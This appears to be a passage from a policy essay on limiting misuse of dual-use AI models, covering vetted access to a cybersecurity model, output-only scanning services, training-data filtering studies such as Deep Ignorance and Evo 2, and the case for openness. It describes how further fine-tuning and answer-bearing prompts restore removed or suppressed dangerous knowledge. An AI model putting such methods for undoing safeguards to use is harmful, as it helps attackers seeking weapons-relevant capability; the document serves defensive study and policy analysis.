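Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. These are reasonable signs of a genuine business, but they exclude new firms and talented testers who work alone. Most users must also let Anthropic keep records of what they do, which may be awkward for anyone with confidential work. The records let Anthropic notice misuse by someone who passed the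 checks and withdraw their access.

Companies can also release a model's output without giving users the model. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. Customers of this service can't ask it to write an attack. The output can still help an attacker, since a repair reveals where the flaw was, but much less than the model would.

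The companies' decisions about access also affect competition, because a security company with a stronger model can offer a better service than a rival without one. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Lobbying is easier for a large bank than for a rural hospital, though the hospital may need more help. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work. IBBIS already plays that role for the protein data, which it doesn't sell.

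### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Vetting users doesn't work once a model's weights are public, so some developers of open models have tried to limit what the model learns. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. Evo 2 learned to predict and generate DNA from much of the rest of the living world but did poorly on the excluded viruses. That makes it less useful for making a human virus more dangerous, but also for developing a vaccine against one.

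In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of identical design from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filter first searched for terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main training text. A more precise version passed some of these documents to a second program, which removed only those it classified as a real concern. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

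The researchers then tested the models on biology questions relevant to biological weapons, taken from a public multiple-choice benchmark. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46% on this benchmark, so O'Brien and colleagues removed any question that other models could answer without reading it. They also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. In this harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

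More importantly, the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Developers usually suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, and a few hundred steps of further training can often undo this. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as many as the best of the usual methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid the suppression in the other models but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered ones. A company that adapts a filtered model is therefore less likely to remove the protection by accident.

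This protection is limited. Other researchers have since used further training to restore some of Evo 2's missing abilities, and none of the defences in *Deep Ignorance* withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt. Even without further training, the filtered models could answer many questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model. The model therefore helps such a person less, but a beginner may still need it to explain the passage.

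It is also uncertain how well the result applies to stronger models. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model answered 50% of the original benchmark correctly, barely more than the score from always choosing the longest answer, so there was little knowledge to remove. A much more capable model might use the general biology that remained to work out some of what the filter removed. The questions also tested knowledge of facts, not laboratory skill. Several leading companies have said that they filter training data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

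The researchers also trained models on false information about dangerous biology, expecting this to be a better safeguard than only filtering out the real information. It was not clearly better, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about dangerous biology, perhaps because the false documents still taught them what such questions usually look like.

### What each restriction costs

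The restrictions differ in what honest researchers lose, who cannot get access, and whether the developer can change its mind.

| Option | Cost to honest researchers | Who is shut out | Whether the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of weights | Months of waiting | Everyone except early partners, until the next stage | It can cancel the next stage but not recall the last one |
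| Gated access to a hosted model | Applications, monitoring, and filters that block harmless work | Newcomers, people without an institution, and users in unsupported countries | It can end access within hours but not undo what users have done |
| Gated access to data or code | Applications and limits on what they can share | People without a suitable employer or project | It can refuse new users but not recall existing copies |
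| Excluded training data | A model that is poor at the excluded subject | Everyone who works on that subject, however trustworthy | It can add the data to a later model but not remove knowledge from a released one |
| Open release | None from the restriction | Only people without the computers or skills to use it | No |

Withholding data from training is the least selective of these restrictions, because the model lacks the knowledge for every user, including virologists who can prove their identity. Developers also have to decide early what to exclude, because changing the filter means repeating expensive training. The great advantage of exclusion is that it still offers some protection after a model is stolen or leaked, when vetting users no longer helps.

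Developers can combine data filtering with gated access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a model trained on filtered data and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get help with dangerous viruses that an anonymous user would not. The model can still use information supplied in its prompt, which is a weakness when the weights are public but useful when the company controls the prompt.

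Gated access depends on the quality of the vetting, which the companies could measure. They could hire outside specialists to submit false applications, some from invented firms and some from real employees who state a false purpose, and count how many the reviewers approve. They could also follow up with rejected applicants to estimate how many were legitimate. Without these two rates, the companies couldn't tell whether a short waiting time was due to efficient or careless review.

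### The case for openness

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) summarised two years of discussions among researchers, who disagreed strongly about how to balance open inquiry against possible harm. Some thought the later consequences of research were not their concern. The Partnership, a nonprofit coalition whose partners include companies and universities, rejected that view and recommended more review, but it listed a false sense of security and less openness in science among the risks of its own recommendations.

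One argument for openness is that outsiders can check an open result. Research on emergent misalignment advanced quickly because other groups could reproduce the effect in small open models. *Deep Ignorance* also released its models so that others could study what filtering does. By contrast, anyone who doubts the 97% detection rate has to apply to IBBIS for the sensitive data. Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the filters on Fable 5 directly, so outside testers can only try to get past them.

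Openness also limits the power of whoever controls access. Anthropic cut off all its customers in an afternoon because one government told it to, and the customers had no say. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not face that risk. It also does not have to persuade a company in another country that its work is legitimate.

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* argues that open software and hardware help robotics researchers build reliable systems and repeat one another's work. In it, Righetti and Boulanin consider indiscriminate closure very damaging. They treat openness as a matter of degree and list milder measures, such as removing problematic details, releasing a version with fewer functions, or using a licence that forbids certain uses. Of these, a licence burdens honest users least, but it deters only people who respect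 it or fear a lawsuit.

Betaflight, one of their examples, shows how hard a gatekeeper's decision can be. It is free software that controls small drones, and Ukrainian manufacturers now use it widely in drones that explode on impact. Some people would call this misuse and others legitimate self-defence. A committee that vetted Betaflight's users would have had to take a side in a war, and would also have delayed many hobbyists with no military purpose.

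These arguments for openness are strongest for results that give attackers little they could not already get, and for defences that many people need to install. They are weaker for a model that greatly lowers the skill needed to cause a catastrophe, because an open release is permanent and scrutiny comes too late if an attacker is the first to find the danger. But O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to lag only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, restricting a hosted model delays the spread of an ability by perhaps a year, and its benefit depends on how many flaws people repair in that time.
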